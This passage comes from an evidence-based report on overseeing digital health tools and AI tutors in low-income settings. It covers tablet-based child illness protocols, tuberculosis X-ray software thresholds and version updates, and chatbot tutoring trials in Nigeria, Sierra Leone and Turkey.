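Unrecorded consultations are an obvious explanation, but nobody knows the true number of cases, and staff also make mistakes when they copy figures from paper registers. For measles, the tablets recorded more cases than the routine reports did (4,355 against 2,508). In 2017 alone, the tablets recorded about 790 cases and the routine reports about 80, so a monitor who had only the tablet data would have seen an outbreak. Bernasconi and colleagues call it a falsely reported epidemic.

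### Complete records of incomplete examinations

Blanchet and colleagues learned from interviews and clinic visits that some nurses in Burkina Faso examined the child in their own way and filled in the tablet at the end of the consultation. This saved time when the waiting room was full, but it made the program useless as a guide, because its advice arrived after the nurse had made up her mind. At headquarters, the record would look like any other. Entry times might reveal this practice, for example if a nurse filled in a whole examination in 40 seconds or ten in a row at the end of the morning, but only if the software stored those times and somebody checked them.

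Clinicians can also enter answers without doing the examination. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024), in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, placed observers in 18 of the Tanzanian trial's 40 facilities. ePOCT+ required a breathing rate before clinicians could continue, although it accepted an estimate. Observers saw clinicians count breaths for 29% of the children who needed a count. The program also required an answer about convulsions, but clinicians asked about them in 33% of consultations. Since clinicians used the tablet throughout 95% of the consultations, they must have entered many answers that observers did not see them obtain.

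These fields would appear 100% complete at headquarters. Kulinkina and colleagues explain that their finished records had no missing data because every field was mandatory. Complete records are easier to analyse, but requiring an entry does not ensure that it is accurate.

Being observed also seems to have changed clinicians' behaviour. They used ePOCT+ from start to finish in 95% of consultations with an observer in the room, compared with 76% in the main trial. The researchers in Burkina Faso told each clinic about their visit a day in advance, so the 79% they recorded may also be better than on an ordinary day.

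Health workers can also deliberately enter false answers to reach the treatment they want. A nurse who wants to give the coughing boy amoxicillin, perhaps because his mother expects it, can enter 44 breaths instead of 36. Headquarters would then see a correctly treated case of pneumonia. None of these evaluations found anyone doing this, but it would be hard to detect. The best clue might be an unusually large number of breathing rates just above 40.

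Users of ePOCT+ had less reason to invent a breathing rate, because they could overrule the program and add a drug by hand. In Rwanda, about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were added this way. These additions reduce adherence but help oversight, since a monitor can see the disagreement and ask about it. Some prescriptions apparently still went unrecorded. In Tanzanian facilities with the tool, observers saw clinicians prescribe antibiotics to 37.3% of children, while the clinicians' own entries from the same facilities and days showed 30.6%. The gap was about as large in facilities without the tool, so the comparison between the two groups still holds, but a dashboard based on clinicians' entries would have understated antibiotic use in both.

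### Flat batteries, new staff and missing supervisors

Tablets also have technical problems. Nurses in Burkina Faso told Blanchet and colleagues that the software sometimes froze mid-consultation and deleted everything they had entered. Some clinics went back to the paper register because of battery problems. In the Tanzanian trial, assistants at the facilities using ePOCT+ reported computer problems on 7.3% of days and power cuts on 6.1%. In Rwanda, such problems stopped enrolment on only about 1% of days, so they are not inevitable.

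IeDA's tablets sent in their data at least once a week, according to *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*. If no data arrives, the battery may be dead, the network may be down or the nurse may have stopped using the tablet, and somebody has to telephone the clinic to find out why.

Trained staff also leave. In July 2017, 62 of the 198 health workers expected to use the tablet in IeDA clinics (31%) had never had the training. Terre des hommes had trained their predecessors, who had since moved to other districts. About 36% of nurses had changed in the previous 12 months. Project records would have shown a completed course for every clinic, so noticing the problem would have required comparing the names on the course lists with the names of the people logging in.

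Supervisors were supposed to catch much of this. IeDA's plan called for district health teams to visit every clinic monthly, but while Terre des hommes was still running the project, the teams told researchers that they lacked the money, vehicles and time. The handover to the ministry was due to begin in December 2017, and the evaluations do not cover the visits after that. The visits probably did not become more frequent once the charity's money was gone. Missed visits do not show up in the tablet data, so a monitor would have to track them separately.

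Follow-up checks on patients can also end when a trial does. When ePOCT+ moved into routine use in Rwanda, the researchers dropped the day-7 phone call from the protocol. Without those calls, a dashboard can still show a low rate of antibiotic prescribing, but not whether the children who went home without antibiotics got better.

Those calls are not easy to replace with something cheaper. During the trial, community health workers visited some of the families the callers could not reach and reported far fewer clinical failures than the callers did. Kulinkina and colleagues suspected that these reports were unreliable and left them out of the analysis. Without the calls for comparison, they would have had no reason for suspicion, and the results would have looked excellent.

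### Old rules and unused dashboards

A fixed program can go out of date if nobody updates its rules. In Burkina Faso, ease of updating was at first an argument for tablets. When the ministry revised its IMCI protocol in 2016, developers put the new rules into the software and loaded it onto each tablet, which was quicker than distributing new booklets and retraining every nurse. But the updates continue only as long as someone pays for them. A tablet that rarely connects to the internet can also keep applying old rules after everyone else has adopted the new ones. Its records would be complete and consistent, so the problem would be visible only if each record included a version number. None of these evaluations reports harm from an outdated rule, so this danger is inferred more than observed.

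Dashboards help only with what they measure. In Tanzania, the ePOCT+ team regularly sent clinicians comparisons of their facilities, mainly on antibiotic prescribing and how often they used the program. Antibiotic prescribing fell and appeared to keep falling during the trial. Tan and colleagues note that this support did not target the examination of the child, and clinicians continued to skip most of its steps. At Penda, too, clinicians resolved more red alerts only after managers began coaching them.

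In other places, managers may not have used the data at all. Adamawa's tablet data and routine reports went into the same software platform, so anyone with access could have compared the two malaria totals in 2018. But the discrepancy was still growing in 2021. Managers may not have looked, or they may have noticed it and been unable to fix it.

### Babyl and the loss of a supplier

Babyl, a telehealth service in Rwanda, ended for a reason that could not have appeared in any clinic data. It belonged to Babylon Health, a British company, and started in 2016. Patients could use it from a basic phone. A nurse took the call, used software to help judge how urgent the problem was, and could arrange for a doctor to call back. More than two million people registered, and in 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement with the company.

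Babylon collapsed in 2023, and its subsidiary Babyl closed. A monitor at the health ministry could have seen busy phone lines and satisfied patients almost to the end. The warning signs were in Babylon's accounts and share price. Its shares had lost nearly all their value since the company listed in New York in 2021.

A clinic that loses an IMCI tablet still has the nurse and the paper booklet, and nurses in Burkina Faso went back to paper whenever they had to. Babyl's patients, by contrast, lost access to its nurses and doctors as well as its software. A ministry can ask in advance for the right to keep the patient records and run the software itself, but it would still need money and staff to run the service.

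### What language models change

Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026) write in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* that earlier rule-based tools brought modest average gains and often made work slower. Language models can remove much of the extra typing those tools required. A nurse could write "18 months, cough 3 days, hot, breathing fast" in her own words, and AI Consult already works from the notes that Penda's clinicians have to write anyway. A model can also respond to problems that a flowchart leaves out.

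The drawback is that experts can no longer check all the advice in advance. In a rule-based program, the boy's case depends on eight yes-or-no facts: three danger signs, fast breathing, chest indrawing, stridor, a stiff neck and the malaria test. These can combine in 2⁸, or 256, ways. A computer can list the program's advice for every combination, and a paediatrician could read the list in an afternoon. A real tool has many more questions, but experts can still go through it rule by rule and see exactly which advice changes when someone changes a rule.

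Free text has no such list. Nurses can describe the same boy in countless ways, and a model may give different advice for two descriptions that mean the same thing, or even for the same description entered twice. Experts can grade a sample of answers, as the doctors in Rwanda did, but their grades no longer apply once the model changes.

Free text may also weaken the examination, the one thing that IeDA clearly improved. A fixed program includes a question about convulsions every time, whereas a language model starts from what the nurse has written. If she did not think of convulsions, the model has to detect the omission. Developers can instruct it to include such questions, but each one brings back some of the work that free text was meant to save.

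Brey and colleagues recommend combining a language model, which would handle the conversation, with fixed rules taken from the guidelines. (Two of the four work for the Gates Foundation, which funded the Penda trial.) Noora's triage system in India already does something similar. For the coughing boy, a model would find the breathing rate in the nurse's notes, and a rule would decide whether it meant pneumonia. Experts could check the rule once and then check a sample of the model's readings for accuracy. They would still need someone in the room, at least occasionally, to find out whether the nurse had counted his breaths.

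## Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis without a radiologist

Software that reads chest X-rays, known as computer-aided detection, works from the image itself, so it does not need a nurse to count anything. Tuberculosis is common in many places with hardly any radiologists. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted this software in place of a human reader.

Oversight is also easier here than for medical advice or text messages, because a laboratory can test a patient's sputum for tuberculosis without a radiologist. But programmes mostly test the people the software flags, so the patients it misses are as hard to find as urgent messages that a clinic has sorted as routine.

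### What WHO accepted

WHO says that software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over in populations where tuberculosis screening is recommended. The recommendation is conditional, so countries need not adopt it, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains the decision. An expert panel reviewed three independent evaluations of three products without knowing the brand names. When each program was set to catch 90% of patients with laboratory-confirmed disease, its accuracy was in much the same range as that of human readers. The panel added that in many places a general practitioner with no radiology training would otherwise read the X-rays, and may be less skilled than the readers in the studies.

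The recommendation covers only frontal digital X-rays and tuberculosis of the lungs. The panel had no data on whether the software could identify other lung diseases, which matters when it replaces a radiologist who could look for them. A man with lung cancer may get a low tuberculosis score and go home, and no sputum test will reveal the mistake.

In June 2025, WHO approved six software products that had passed independent testing, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, a notice republished by the patient group EATG (2025). WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

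A draft WHO specification for manufacturers (2024) covers only software meant to replace the person who reads the X-ray, and excludes products that assist that person. It does not require a clinician to review each output. A trained radiographer still takes the X-ray and checks its quality.

*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) lists prisons among its priority settings. It cites a study in South African prisons in which screening with the software found cases that asking about symptoms had missed. Other evaluations come from city clinics, rural districts and a Manila slum. None of these took place in a refugee camp, so a programme there would have to find out for itself how well the software worked.

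### From a score to a sputum test

CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100. The screening programme chooses a threshold, and people whose X-rays score above it give a sputum sample. The laboratory usually runs Xpert, an automated test that detects the bacterium's DNA.

A low threshold catches more patients but sends more people without tuberculosis for a test. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for version 7 of CAD4TB in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*. They pooled five studies of community screening in South Africa and compared the scores of 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without.

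The table applies their results to 1,000 people, 20 of whom are assumed to have tuberculosis. Their cost totals imply about $17 per sputum test and $4 per X-ray, including the software reading.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Patients missed | Sputum tests | Cost of X-rays and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 558 | $13,400 |
| 10 | 17 | 3 | 467 | $11,800 |
| 17 | 16 | 4 | 363 | $10,100 |
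| 24 | 15 | 5 | 303 | $9,000 |
| 50 (developer's setting) | 12 | 8 | 113 | $5,800 |
| No X-ray, test everyone | – | – | 1,000 | $16,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 24 to 5 costs about $1,500 for each additional patient flagged. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had tuberculosis, each one would cost about twice as much. No radiologist can say which threshold is right, because that depends on how much the programme can spend and how many tests the laboratory can run.

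WHO's target for a screening test is to flag at least 90% of people with tuberculosis and clear at least 70% of everyone else. The software did not meet both targets at any threshold in these communities, and the human expert did no better. Counting any abnormality as a positive result, the expert flagged 86% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 50% of the others, while the software at a threshold of 10 flagged 85% and cleared 54%.

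The patients the software missed may be less likely to infect others. Of 44 patients who were probably infectious, it flagged all 44 at a threshold of 5 and 41 at a threshold of 17. However, the researchers used a cavity visible on the X-ray as one sign that a patient was infectious, which probably favours software that reads X-rays.

### Two products in Dhaka

The software did much better in Bangladesh. Three screening centres in Dhaka asked everyone for sputum, whatever their X-ray showed, so people with low scores also had test results. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) selected 12,890 of these people, a third of whom had tuberculosis. They ran the X-rays through two versions each of CAD4TB and qXR, which is made by the Indian company Qure.ai.

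The centres' radiologists flagged 88.2% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 62.8% of people without it. The researchers then set each program to flag the same share of people with tuberculosis.

| Reader | People without tuberculosis correctly cleared |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 62.8% |
| CAD4TB version 6 | 64.1% |
| CAD4TB version 7 | 76.0% |
| qXR version 2 | 70.2% |
| qXR version 3 | 76.6% |

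The newer versions would therefore have spared about 13 in every 100 people without tuberculosis a sputum test. The paper is unclear about what the radiologists counted as abnormal. Its other counts imply that they flagged 95% of people with tuberculosis and cleared only 46% of those without it, presumably using a looser definition, so the size of the software's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table.

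Everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, whereas 57% of the South African patients had none. People who feel ill tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. At a threshold of 50, version 7 of CAD4TB missed about 10% of patients in Dhaka and 38% in the South African communities. A programme that copied its threshold from the Dhaka study could miss nearly four times as many patients as expected.

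### The people nobody tests

In the example with a threshold of 24, the laboratory tests 303 people, 15 of whom have tuberculosis. Those results would be the same whether the software had missed no patients or 50.

To estimate how many patients it misses, the programme has to test some people who score below the threshold. Suppose it screens 15,000 people a year, and 10,450 of them score below 24. Testing a random tenth of those would take 1,045 tests and cost about $17,700. The sample would include about seven people with tuberculosis, which implies about 70 missed in total. With so few cases in the sample, the true total could be anywhere from about 30 to 140. Even so, the programme would learn that it was missing dozens of people, without needing a radiologist.

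The programme can find more patients per test by testing a larger share of the people who score just below the threshold. In the example, about one in 75 people scoring between 17 and 24 has tuberculosis, compared with one in 230 of those scoring below 5. The programme still has to test some people with the lowest scores, because two of the five missed patients are in that group. When it estimates the total, it has to adjust for having tested some groups more than others.

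Laboratory results can also be wrong, which is why tuberculosis programmes have long had technicians' sputum slides rechecked blind. In Scott and colleagues' cost model, testing 10,000 people with Xpert alone finds 65 of the 100 who have tuberculosis and wrongly diagnoses 198 who do not. At those rates, the 1,045 tests below the threshold would detect about five of the seven patients and produce about 21 false positives. A programme that counted every positive as a case would greatly overestimate how many patients the software missed. Programmes should therefore confirm positives by growing the bacteria in a culture, which can take weeks.

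Two recent changes could make such sampling cheaper and easier. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* announces recommendations for tongue swabs, which help people who cannot cough up sputum, and for pooling. In pooling, the laboratory mixes several people's samples and retests them separately only if the mixture is positive. This suits people below the threshold because nearly all of them are negative. With groups of four, 100 people might need about 30 tests.

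### Setting a threshold on site

The most rigorous way to choose a threshold is to run a local research study modelled on WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds*. Few programmes can afford one. Stop TB Partnership's practical guide, *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, lists cheaper strategies, down to one called "set and forget".

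*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, where a threshold based on earlier studies missed most of the abnormal X-rays. The team started with a threshold of 60 for version 5 of CAD4TB. A radiologist later read all the X-rays without seeing the scores and judged 198 of the first 1,090 people to have abnormal lungs. The software had flagged only 54 of them. The team had sent home 131 people who should have given sputum, and it collected samples from 109 of them at home. It then lowered the threshold to 25.

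A radiologist can serve as a second check on the software, even from another city and days later, but the one in this project judged the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis to be normal. The project also tested anyone with symptoms, whatever their X-ray looked like, but about four in five of the confirmed patients had no symptoms. It did not test people without symptoms if the software and the radiologist both cleared their X-rays, so the true number of cases was probably higher than 99.

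In Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) set the threshold for its X-ray reading software, CAD4TB, with a method that needs almost no research staff. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) report it in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. Before MSF introduced the software, radiologists on its screening truck had sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran 641 of the earlier X-rays through CAD4TB and found that a threshold of 27 would have sent the same share for testing. MSF started with a slightly lower threshold of 25.

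The laboratory could take about 30 referrals a day from a truck that screened up to 87 people, so the limit was about 35% of those screened. After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), only about two over the limit, and MSF raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, MSF raised it again, to 32.

| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 7,994 | 5,658 |
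| Referred because of their score | 2,608 (32.6%) | 1,396 (24.7%) |
| Share of tests that were positive | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| Positive tests per 1,000 people screened | 49 | 42 |

At the higher threshold, the laboratory found about 38 fewer cases than it would have at the earlier rate of 49 per 1,000 people. A manager who looked only at the share of positive tests would miss this drop and think the programme had improved. The truck moved between neighbourhoods, so the second group may have had less tuberculosis. MSF cannot tell whether that explains the drop, because it tested people below the threshold only if they had symptoms or a radiologist was concerned. Testing a random sample of the others would have helped it find out.

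Elsewhere, doctors sometimes order tests for people with low scores. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes district clinics in Viet Nam where doctors decided whom to test. Every quarter, the researchers compared testing rates above and below the score threshold. These tests are worth recording, but their results cannot replace a random sample because doctors presumably chose the people who worried them.

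### New versions, old thresholds

A carefully chosen threshold can become unsuitable when the developer updates the software. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran the KwaZulu-Natal X-rays through three successive versions. The versions distinguished people with tuberculosis from people without it about equally well, but they scored the X-rays very differently on the 100-point scale.

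| CAD4TB version | Sent for a sputum test at threshold 40 | Patients missed at threshold 40, out of 99 | Threshold that best matched the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11 | 47 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33 | 20 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would have missed three times as many patients.

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a South Korean product, changed in the opposite direction. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared two versions on 2,708 screening X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. At the old threshold of 0.217, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new version flagged 36% more people for a test and found 7% more patients. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought both figures back to about the old version's levels.

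Errors that raise the scores are easier to notice than errors that lower them. If an update raises the scores, the laboratory has too many samples within days, and somebody complains. If it lowers them, the laboratory has less work and the programme saves money, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for missed patients.

A sudden change in the share of people flagged is a useful warning and costs nothing to monitor. A programme can also keep a set of old X-rays with known laboratory results and run them through each new version of the software before using it on patients. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand (2025) did something similar nationally when it tested version 7 of CAD4TB on 1,012 X-rays from the Thai population. The set must include people with low scores. Codlin and colleagues warn that their own set cannot be used to choose a threshold, because most people in it with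 normal X-rays had never had a sputum test.

Programmes also need to know when the software has been updated. Developers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets, according to Fehr and colleagues, who want regulators to require disclosure. In its 2024 draft, WHO asks manufacturers to list the versions, with the changes and the reasons for them. A programme could also require in its contract that no update take effect until the programme has run its own X-rays through the new version.

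### Age, HIV and past tuberculosis

Using one threshold for everyone can also work badly for particular groups. Researchers often compare groups using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect software would give 1. Scott and colleagues found lower AUCs in four groups.

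| Group | AUC in this group | AUC in other people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Living with HIV | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Had tuberculosis before | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| No symptoms | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The first two results matter most, because older people and people with HIV are more likely to die of tuberculosis. The evidence on HIV is mixed. The KwaZulu-Natal team tested earlier versions of CAD4TB and found no clear difference between people with and without HIV, but only 41 of its patients with confirmed tuberculosis had HIV, compared with 141 in the newer study.

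Past tuberculosis can leave permanent changes in the lungs that look like active disease. Codlin and colleagues found that the newer Lunit version did better than the old one in people with past tuberculosis (0.73 against 0.67), but worse than it did in people who had never had the disease (0.81). Radiologists have the same difficulty, so bringing back a human reader would not solve the problem. Among people in Dhaka without active tuberculosis, radiologists correctly cleared 67% of those who had never had the disease but only 38% of those who had.

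A programme could use a lower threshold for people with HIV or, if there are few of them, give them all a sputum test. It would have to test enough people below the threshold in each group to know whether either measure is needed. The sample of 1,045, with its seven patients, is much too small to divide by age and HIV status.

### What a message service can copy

A service that triages symptoms with a language model also has a threshold, even if nobody has written down a number. Penda's staff changed theirs when they reworded the instructions that determine which alerts are red. A service can choose its threshold as a tuberculosis programme does, by comparing the harm from missed cases with the number of messages its nurses can handle. It can also test every new version of the model on messages that clinicians have already labelled, much as Rwanda could reuse its test questions.

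A service that triages women's messages about maternal health has no equivalent of the sputum test. A blood pressure reading would help to identify pre-eclampsia, but no single test covers everything women write about. For most messages, the service has to pay a clinician for an opinion, which another clinician may dispute, or find out later what happened to the woman.

Tuberculosis tends to develop over weeks or months, so when a programme tests a random sample of people below the threshold, any patient it finds can usually still start treatment. By contrast, an audit of last week's messages may come too late for a woman with pre-eclampsia.

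## AI tutors in Nigerian and Sierra Leonean schools

Checking late does less harm in a school than in a message service, because a teacher who learns in March that a tutoring program taught a wrong method in February can usually still teach the right one. Knowing what to check for is harder, because a program can answer every question correctly and still leave pupils worse at solving problems on their own.

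### Twelve afternoons in Benin City

In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City, Edo State, Nigeria, stayed after class to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the programme for the World Bank. In each of twelve 90-minute sessions, a teacher introduced a topic from the national curriculum and gave the class a first prompt to type. The prompts instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor rather than simply give answers. Pupils then worked in pairs at shared computers while the teacher walked around the room.

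Fifty-two percent of the eligible pupils volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 657 of the volunteers to the sessions and 671 to a control group that had only its normal lessons. Afterwards, both groups took a test on paper.

| Measure | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| English | 0.24 SD |
| Digital skills | 0.14 SD |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 SD |
| Whole test | 0.31 SD |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 SD |

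The World Bank's publicity leads with the gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the whole test, but that test includes questions about AI, which the control group had no reason to study. The gain of 0.24 in English is more useful. It would move a middle-ranked pupil past about 9% of the others. The result on the schools' exam is reassuring, because the schools ran it independently and it covered much more material than the six weeks of sessions.

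Since the researchers drew both groups from volunteers, enthusiasm for the programme cannot explain the difference between them, but the results may not apply to pupils who did not volunteer. A bigger problem is that the control group had no extra sessions. Pupils in the programme spent about 13 more hours on English, with a teacher, a partner and a lesson plan as well as a chatbot. Three of the researchers concede in a World Bank blog post, *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, that they cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot. They argue that it probably mattered a good deal, because after-school teaching in groups usually achieves less than this. That is plausible, but testing it would require a third group with the same teachers and hours but no AI.

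Many pupils also missed the final test. In the programme, 422 of 657 took it (64%), compared with 337 of 671 in the control group (50%). De Simone and colleagues calculate that even in the worst case this imbalance leaves an effect of 0.26 SD on the whole test, which seems too optimistic. Their method removes the best scorers from the programme group until both groups have the same share of pupils tested, which means removing about a fifth of the programme's tested pupils. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top fifth lowers the average by nearly 0.4 SD, more than the entire effect, so the true worst case is probably close to zero. That case is unlikely, however, and a different adjustment for the missing pupils gave 0.27 SD. The result also depends heavily on one large school, and falls to 0.16 SD without it.

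Pupils attended 72% of the sessions on average. Floods, teacher strikes and after-school jobs kept some away, according to an earlier World Bank post, *From chalkboards to chatbots*. Each day of attendance added about 0.03 SD. From this, De Simone and colleagues project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD over a full school year. The projection assumes that pupils keep learning at the same rate, and there is some evidence that they don't. *How Is AI Disrupting Teachers’ Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) describes a trial of EIDU, a program that adapts exercises to each child, in 291 Kenyan pre-primary schools. Children gained 0.53 SD overall, but the effect was more limited later in the trial.

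In Edo State, pupils with better earlier grades gained more, as did pupils from better-off families, some of whom had used computers before. Girls appeared to gain much more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues warn that one girls' school with low earlier scores may account for this.

### Gemini in mathematics lessons

A trial in Sierra Leone had a better comparison, because its pupils used the chatbot during ordinary mathematics lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools in Port Loko District from October to December 2025. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to lead pupils through a problem step by step. They asked teachers to use it in two of the four weekly mathematics periods, or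 12 hours over eight weeks. The other classrooms had normal lessons.

Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 SD more in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The interval is wide because there were only 48 classes and they differed a lot. Without adjustment for pupils' starting scores, the estimate is 0.22 SD and the data are compatible with no effect. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classrooms started slightly behind.

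The average hides large differences between pupils. The table's figures for grade 8 and for pupils one standard deviation above or below average come from combining the published estimates.

| Pupils | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All | 0.26 SD |
| One SD below average at the start | 0.06 SD |
| Average at the start | 0.25 SD |
| One SD above average at the start | 0.45 SD |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 SD |
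| Grade 8 | 0.35 SD |

The stronger pupils gained most, and Google and Fab AI report this prominently. They report the grade 7 result, a small but statistically significant loss, only in an appendix table and without comment. The loss could be due to chance, since there were just 16 grade 7 classrooms, nine of which used Gemini. Grade 8 pupils may also have done better partly because they knew more mathematics to begin with. A ministry should still want an explanation for the loss before giving Gemini to 12- and 13-year-olds.

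Adam and Lester describe two older Indian programs, Mindspark and Chimple, that showed the opposite pattern and helped the weakest pupils most. Both choose exercises at the child's level, whereas with a chatbot the child must write a sensible question and read the reply. Most of the Sierra Leonean teachers in focus groups mentioned poor reading and writing as an obstacle. But pupils' starting reading scores did not predict who gained, so literacy cannot be the whole explanation.

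Google helped run the trial of its own product. Its researchers led the collaboration and the writing of the report. Its charitable arm, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. To guard against bias, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, Fab AI led the evaluation, and a separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

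The two groups may not have spent equal time on mathematics. Four 45-minute periods a week come to 24 hours over eight weeks, and some classes logged more than 24 hours with Gemini. They must have used it in nearly every lesson or found extra time. One teacher of a control class also organised additional lessons to help those pupils keep up.

### What the adults in the room could notice

In both countries a teacher was present throughout, which many camp schools could not provide. The researchers mainly asked the teachers to keep pupils on topic and help those who were stuck. In Edo State, the three days of training also covered hallucinations. The World Bank's researchers write that teachers helped pupils identify them, but do not say how many the teachers found.

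An English teacher can presumably recognise a bad explanation of the past tense if she sees it. But a Nigerian session had about 30 pupils, or 15 pairs. One teacher dividing the 90 minutes equally could spend six minutes with each pair, and nobody would watch the other 84 minutes of its conversation. The Sierra Leonean classes averaged 36 pupils and had shorter lessons, so a teacher had at most two and a half minutes per pair. One teacher described pupils "calling from all angles" for help.

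The teachers were also learning from the program they supervised. Between 16 and 20 of them took part in the Sierra Leonean focus groups, and 12 said Gemini had added to their own knowledge. One had learned that a zero holding an empty place in a number is called a "placeholder". That is correct, and probably useful for the next lesson. But a teacher who first meets an idea on a pupil's screen is unlikely to notice when the explanation is wrong.

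Teachers did notice things that take no expertise in mathematics to spot. Five mentioned that pairs in the same class were getting different examples, and two said Gemini had gone off topic, once to angles when the class was working on whole numbers. The researchers sorted the teachers' remarks into 43 topics, and none concerns a mathematical mistake by Gemini, so either it made few mistakes or nobody caught them.

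Each trial also had monitors, who mostly watched the logistics. In Edo State they recorded attendance, punctuality, power, internet and how engaged pupils seemed. In Sierra Leone, each school had a monitor to charge tablets, fix technical problems and log cancelled lessons. The researchers told these monitors to stay out of the classroom where possible so that they would not change how teachers taught.

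De Simone and colleagues describe no review of the Edo conversations, though they recommend studying such conversations in future. They publish no error rate or count of safety incidents. Google and Fab AI recorded every conversation, 113,344 messages in all, and used another Gemini model to classify them. It classified 97.4% of messages as part of conversations on the lesson's topics, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages as giving a direct solution. The share of messages in conversations where pupils mainly wanted the answer fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in late November.

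These are useful measures of how pupils used the program, if the classifications are accurate. They do not measure whether the mathematics was right. Google and Fab AI also publish no error rate or count of safety incidents. A mathematics teacher could have estimated the error rate in five hours by reading 300 of Gemini's messages, chosen at random, at a minute each. If she found no mistakes, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. Google replaced the model with a newer version on 18 November, during the trial, so she would have needed to sample messages from before and after the change.

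### Why correct answers are not enough

A patient benefits when a clinical officer follows correct advice, even if the officer doesn't understand it, but a pupil who copies a correct answer may learn nothing from it. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot for 1/2 + 1/3, writes down 5/6, and does the same for nine more sums. All ten answers are correct, but if she never had to find a common denominator herself, she may be unable to add 1/4 and 1/5 the next day.

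The best evidence that this happens comes from a large high school in Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes in the autumn of 2023 for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice: their textbooks and notes, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, or a restricted version of that chatbot.

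The table adds the estimated effects to the average scores of the textbook group.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Restricted chatbot | 65% | 32% |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Pupils who used the restricted chatbot scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, and about the same in the exam.

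Bastani and colleagues conclude that most of the harm came from pupils copying the chatbot's answers. The most common message pupils sent was "What is the answer?" The chatbot was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But pupils did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning was most often wrong, which suggests that learning wrong methods from it was not the main problem.

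The conclusion is likely but not certain. In the analysis that accounts for the chatbot's mistakes, the estimated exam loss on problems it always got right is about 3.5 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Today's models would solve nearly all of these problems. That removes the danger of wrong methods but also makes copying more rewarding.

The restricted version differed in its instructions, which drew on work by the school's teachers. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions included the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it. They also described a mistake some pupils would make, reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, and how to respond to it. They told the model to ask for the pupil's own work first, give small hints and never reveal the full solution.

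Here too, experts did their work in advance. Teachers wrote solutions and listed common mistakes for 57 problems, and every pupil in the third group benefited without a teacher reading the chats. The researchers introduced the correct solutions and the refusal to give answers together, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference. Pupils who used the restricted chatbot also learned no more than those who used a textbook, at least by the end of the same session. The pupils were fairly privileged, as about three-quarters had two parents with degrees.

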